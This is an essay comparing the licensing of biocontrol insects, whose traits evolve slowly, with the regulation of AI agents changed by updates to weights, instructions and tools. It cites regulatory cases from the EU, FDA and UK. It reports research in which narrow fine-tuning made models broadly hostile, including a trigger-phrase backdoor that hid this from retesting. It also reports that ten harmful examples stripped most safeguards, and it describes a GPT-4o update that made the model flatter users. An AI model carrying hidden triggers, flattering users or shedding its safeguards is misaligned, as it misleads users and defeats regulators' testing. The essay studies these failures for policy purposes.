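The ragwort flea beetle, which New Zealand released even though it can develop on a native plant, has also adapted to a new climate in the United States. In 1969 researchers brought beetles from near Rome to California. People later moved some of their descendants to lowland Oregon, and around 1980 they moved beetles from there to a site about 1,000 metres up Mount Hood. In Italy the adults emerge in late spring, lie dormant through the hot summer and lay eggs in autumn. This timing is poorly suited to Mount Hood, where the beetles can develop for only about six months of the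 year.

In *Post-introduction evolution in the biological control agent Longitarsus jacobaeae* (2012), Szűcs, Schaffner and colleagues compared the Mount Hood beetles with beetles from two lowland sites in Oregon and a cold-adapted Swiss strain. They kept all four groups in the same conditions and repeated the experiment for three years. Lowland females started laying eggs about seven weeks after they emerged, while Mount Hood females started after three weeks, only five days later than the Swiss. The beetle has one generation a year, so this change took fewer than 30 generations.

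The researchers also put beetles from each group on caged plants on the mountain. The next summer they found an average of 29 larvae per plant from the Mount Hood beetles, five from one lowland group and none from the other. Spring runoff had damaged most of the experiment, so these figures come from only a few plants and are weaker evidence than the egg-laying result. Damaged cages also ruined the matching comparison in the lowlands.

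Evolved changes in timing can matter a good deal. In 2001 American officials began releasing a beetle against tamarisk, an imported shrub that crowds desert rivers. The beetle stops breeding when the days grow short, and in the southern states it stopped too early in the year to do well. Bean and colleagues reported in 2012 that it had evolved to wait for shorter days, which helped it spread south, though people had also moved some beetles there. The beetle was still eating tamarisk, as intended, but the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird, often nests in the shrub in that region. Concern for the bird had already led the US Department of Agriculture to end its release programme in 2010.

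Barker and colleagues looked for similar adaptation in the DNA of the hairy weevil, which feeds on yellow starthistle. All the American weevils descend from insects collected at two neighbouring sites in Greece. The first 1,445 were released in California in 1990 and 1991. The researchers compared 303 weevils from Greece, Turkey and the western United States, and looked for genetic variants that were more common in particular climates. Both the native and the introduced populations had such variants, but most of them differed between the two, which suggests that the weevils adapted again after their release.

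This is weaker evidence than the flea beetle experiment. Barker and colleagues used six statistical methods, which seldom picked out the same variants, and they didn't test whether weevils with the variants coped better with heat or cold.

### Whether host range evolves

A release licence depends mostly on what an insect will eat, and a beetle can adapt to cold winters without starting to eat new plants. Using a new plant would probably take several genetic changes, to the insect's senses as well as its enzymes. Van Klinken and Edwards reviewed the evidence in 2002 and thought released insects might get better at using plants already within their fundamental host range, but found little evidence that this had happened quickly.

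Biologists have seldom tested the idea directly. *Response to selection for parasitism of a suboptimal, low‐preference host* (Hopper, Wittmeyer and colleagues, 2021) reports one such test with *Aphelinus rhamni*, a wasp about a millimetre long that lays its eggs in aphids. The wasp is a candidate for release against the soybean aphid and makes little use of another species, the bird cherry-oat aphid. For three generations, the researchers put about 200 wasps in each of three cages with only the bird cherry-oat aphid to attack, and stocked the next cages with their offspring.

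By the second generation, the selected females attacked six times as many of these aphids as unselected females did. By the third, they attacked eight times as many, but the further increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The change was genetic, since some of it persisted in crossbred wasps that had grown up on soybean aphids.

The wasps had started from a low level, though, and even after selection each attacked only about two bird cherry-oat aphids a day, and 40% to 50% of the females produced no offspring on them. Preliminary results after more than 140 generations showed that the wasps still attacked less than half as many of these aphids as soybean aphids. Evolution was fast at first but seems to have reached a limit.

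A wasp in a soybean field would also be under much less pressure to change, because its usual host would be all around it. Even so, this risk has led regulators to reject at least one biocontrol agent, a moth proposed for use against an invasive tree in Florida. When Manrique and colleagues raised the moth for several generations on a native sumac alone, it got better at living on sumac.

Szűcs and colleagues point out that a change in climate tolerance can matter even if host range stays the same. Officials may accept that an insect can eat a certain native plant because the plant grows where the insect would freeze. If the insect adapts to the cold, the plant is no longer safe.

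The evidence on host range is thin but fairly reassuring. When biologists retested the broom beetle after it appeared on tree lucerne, they found it had always been able to use the plant. Most cases of unexpected host use seem to have come from incomplete tests or the wrong insects. So it seems reasonable to rely on a host-range test for decades, as long as someone checks again when the insect reaches a new climate.

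### What can change in an AI agent

Model weights are in one way more stable than a species. They don't mutate, so a file left on a disk will be the same in 30 years, and a regulator can confirm this from its fingerprint. But people can change the weights whenever they like, and an AI agent's behaviour also depends on its scaffold. A personal assistant, for example, could change in any of these ways:

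| What changes | Who can change it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or a customer who pays for further training | The assistant becomes more eager to please |
| Instructions | The developer, a business customer or the user | It stops warning about risky purchases |
| Memory | The assistant itself, as it works | It treats an old request as a standing order |
| Tools | The developer or a business customer | It can now send email as well as read it |
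| Permissions | The user or the user's employer | It can make payments without asking |

A developer can change the weights or standing instructions of a hosted agent for every user within a day, whereas a useful mutation in a beetle has to spread through the population one generation at a time. Memory and permissions also vary from user to user, so two copies of the same licensed agent may behave quite differently after a month. A regulator would have to decide which changes an agent can undergo and still count as the one that was licensed. Carpenter and Ezell raise the same difficulty about companies that modify someone else's model.

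Checking a model's weights would miss a change in its instructions. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, which it said was independent of the model itself. According to the company, the change was live for about 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people.

### Small changes with broad effects

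A small change to an AI model can have large effects on its behaviour, so a regulator can't ignore an update just because it is small. Small changes in released insects generally have small effects. The Mount Hood beetles, for example, changed their timing and became slightly smaller, but they remained recognizable ragwort beetles.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set, the rate was about 6%.

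The researchers also trained models on similar examples in which the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Those models did not turn hostile, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers almost only when the phrase was present, so a regulator who retested it without knowing the phrase would probably have missed the hostility.

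In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) have since produced the effect using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Some of their models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

All these experiments used training data that was bad on purpose, and few companies would knowingly do that to their own product. But a company could weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even ordinary, harmless training data could weaken them somewhat. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than 20 cents.

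In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and accidentally made it flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company later explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked helpful separately. One of them rewarded the model partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

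The update had passed OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI also said that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. This is a problem for any licence that requires the holder to report important changes, because OpenAI would probably have left this one out in good faith.

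### Release pace and review time

Biocontrol reviews can take years because the insect won't change much in the meantime. Undark reported that testing and permitting take between three and 15 years in the United States. In one slow case, the wasp that Hopper and colleagues studied was still a candidate for release in 2021, though researchers had collected it in China in 2005.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model stayed in the lead for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 22 times during a three-year review and more than 100 times during a 15-year one.

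An AI review needn't take years, since testers can run thousands of trials in a day and don't have to wait for organisms to reproduce. Epoch's count also overstates the problem, because it covers the whole industry and companies often keep using a model after a rival has overtaken it. But it leaves out smaller updates. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT.

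A regulator could license one frozen version of a model, which would come closest to the rule about releasing only tested insects. Some developers already offer business customers dated versions that stay the same until the developer withdraws them. A frozen version would suit a hospital or a bank that values predictable behaviour, but the licence would also have to freeze the agent's instructions and tools, and the agent would keep its faults.

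### When a change needs a new review

Lawmakers have tried to avoid requiring a review of every update by defining which ones need it. The EU's AI Act calls for a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

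This rule is sensible for a system that sorts job applications, because the purpose clearly changes if the provider extends the system to deciding whom to dismiss. The rule is harder to apply to an update like the one to GPT-4o, which didn't change the purpose. Providers have to judge whether compliance is affected, and OpenAI's tests had given it no reason to think anything was wrong. A provider may have to do most of a full assessment to find out whether a change requires one.

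For general-purpose models, the European Commission chose a rule that is easier to apply. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company then has a provider's duties, but only for the modification. The Commission expected few modifications to reach this level at first.

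The experiments on fine-tuning suggest that the threshold is far too high to catch many important changes. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion word fragments, and computation rises in proportion to the data, so a company would have to train it on about five trillion more to reach the threshold. If the company used 6,000 examples, as Betley and colleagues did, and each had 500 fragments, the total would be three million, less than a millionth of the threshold. Changing the instructions, tools or permissions uses no training computation at all.

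The Commission designed the threshold to decide when a small company that adapts a large model should take on the original developer's duties, not to detect changes in behaviour. A low threshold would have burdened thousands of firms. Further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer has to keep its documentation up to date.

American medical regulators take a different approach, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A company applying for approval of a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change the company expects to make, how the company will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

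This works well for software that measures tumours on scans, because its purpose is clear and doctors can check its measurements. The maker might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it is at least as accurate as the old one.

The plan would work less well for a general AI agent, because it has to describe specific changes and the device must keep the same intended use. A developer could say in advance that it will train its agent on users' feedback, but it would not have known to list flattery as a risk. It could instead promise that every update will pass a fixed set of tests, but that promise is only as reliable as the tests, and the GPT-4o update had passed OpenAI's.

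Advance approval could still be useful for changes to tools and permissions, which are easier to describe than changes in temperament. For example, a developer could be approved to connect its agent to more calendar services later, but have to apply again before letting it make payments.

### Meta's Muse

British regulators faced this problem in November 2026, when Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in the United Kingdom. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum responded on 16 November with a letter to ministers. The forum, whose members include the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, wrote that it expected companies offering such agents to talk to regulators early, meet existing legal requirements before launch, and check later changes to the product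 against those requirements.

Two of the regulators had reached arrangements with Meta by 24 November. The Competition and Markets Authority said Meta had changed its consumer terms after discussions, and that the regulator would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting as the product develops.

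The regulators are applying existing laws on consumer protection, finance and personal data rather than issuing a licence, and Meta didn't need one overall approval for Muse. But they have addressed what happens after release, which biocontrol licensing controls least. Muse could change as soon as next week, much faster than an insect would, so a regulator who looked only at the launch would soon be out of date.

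The Legal 500 suggests that a new legal assessment may be needed when an update gives an AI agent access to new data, lets it take a new kind of action or reduces human oversight. An assistant that explains a household's spending might later start recommending loans, which could require authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority. An assistant given access to an inbox will read messages from people who have never used it. Either change may affect how the law applies, even if the product's general purpose stays the same.

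These triggers are more practical than a measure of computation because a company knows when it has given its agent a new tool, and an outsider can often check. But the triggers would have missed the GPT-4o update, because the model's access stayed the same and only its manner changed. A regulator would need regular samples of what the agent does to catch that kind of change. The arrangement for Muse may provide something like this, but it depends on Meta's continued cooperation.

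The Legal 500 also advises businesses that use such agents to put change control in their contracts. A shop might let an agent check the status of an order but insist on approving any feature that lets it request refunds. Such clauses could partly substitute for a regulator, since the shop has its own money at stake. They would help individual users less, since users rarely get to negotiate terms with Meta.

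### Updates as repairs

The freedom to change an AI agent also lets its developer fix it. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within about two days of finishing the flawed update, then restored the previous version, which took about another day. It could do this because it had kept the old weights and was running the model itself.

Retraining can also reverse some damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that, like Betley's, had become broadly hostile after narrow training. They reported that retraining on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model linked to the hostility, so a developer might be able to detect the problem before users do.

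The closest biologists can come to a software update is releasing a different strain. In 2002 they introduced Swiss flea beetles to Montana, which were better suited to the winters there than the Italian strain. But a new strain doesn't replace the old one. New Zealand can't swap its Portuguese gorse pod moths for English ones, even though it now knows it should have released the English ones.

A licence that required a full review of every update would give up much of the advantage of being able to fix software after release. If a developer finds that its AI agent has a flaw that lets strangers read users' email, it should fix the flaw that day. A regulator could allow some changes without prior approval, such as restoring a version it had already licensed, removing a tool or requiring a person's consent more often. These changes mostly reduce what the agent can do, so they are less likely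 to create new dangers.

Repairs that involve retraining are harder to exempt because retraining can have side effects. OpenAI had also intended the April 2025 update as an improvement. A regulator might let a developer release an urgent repair at once if the developer keeps the old version ready and submits test results within a few days. This would work only for hosted models, because a developer can't replace copies that people have already downloaded.
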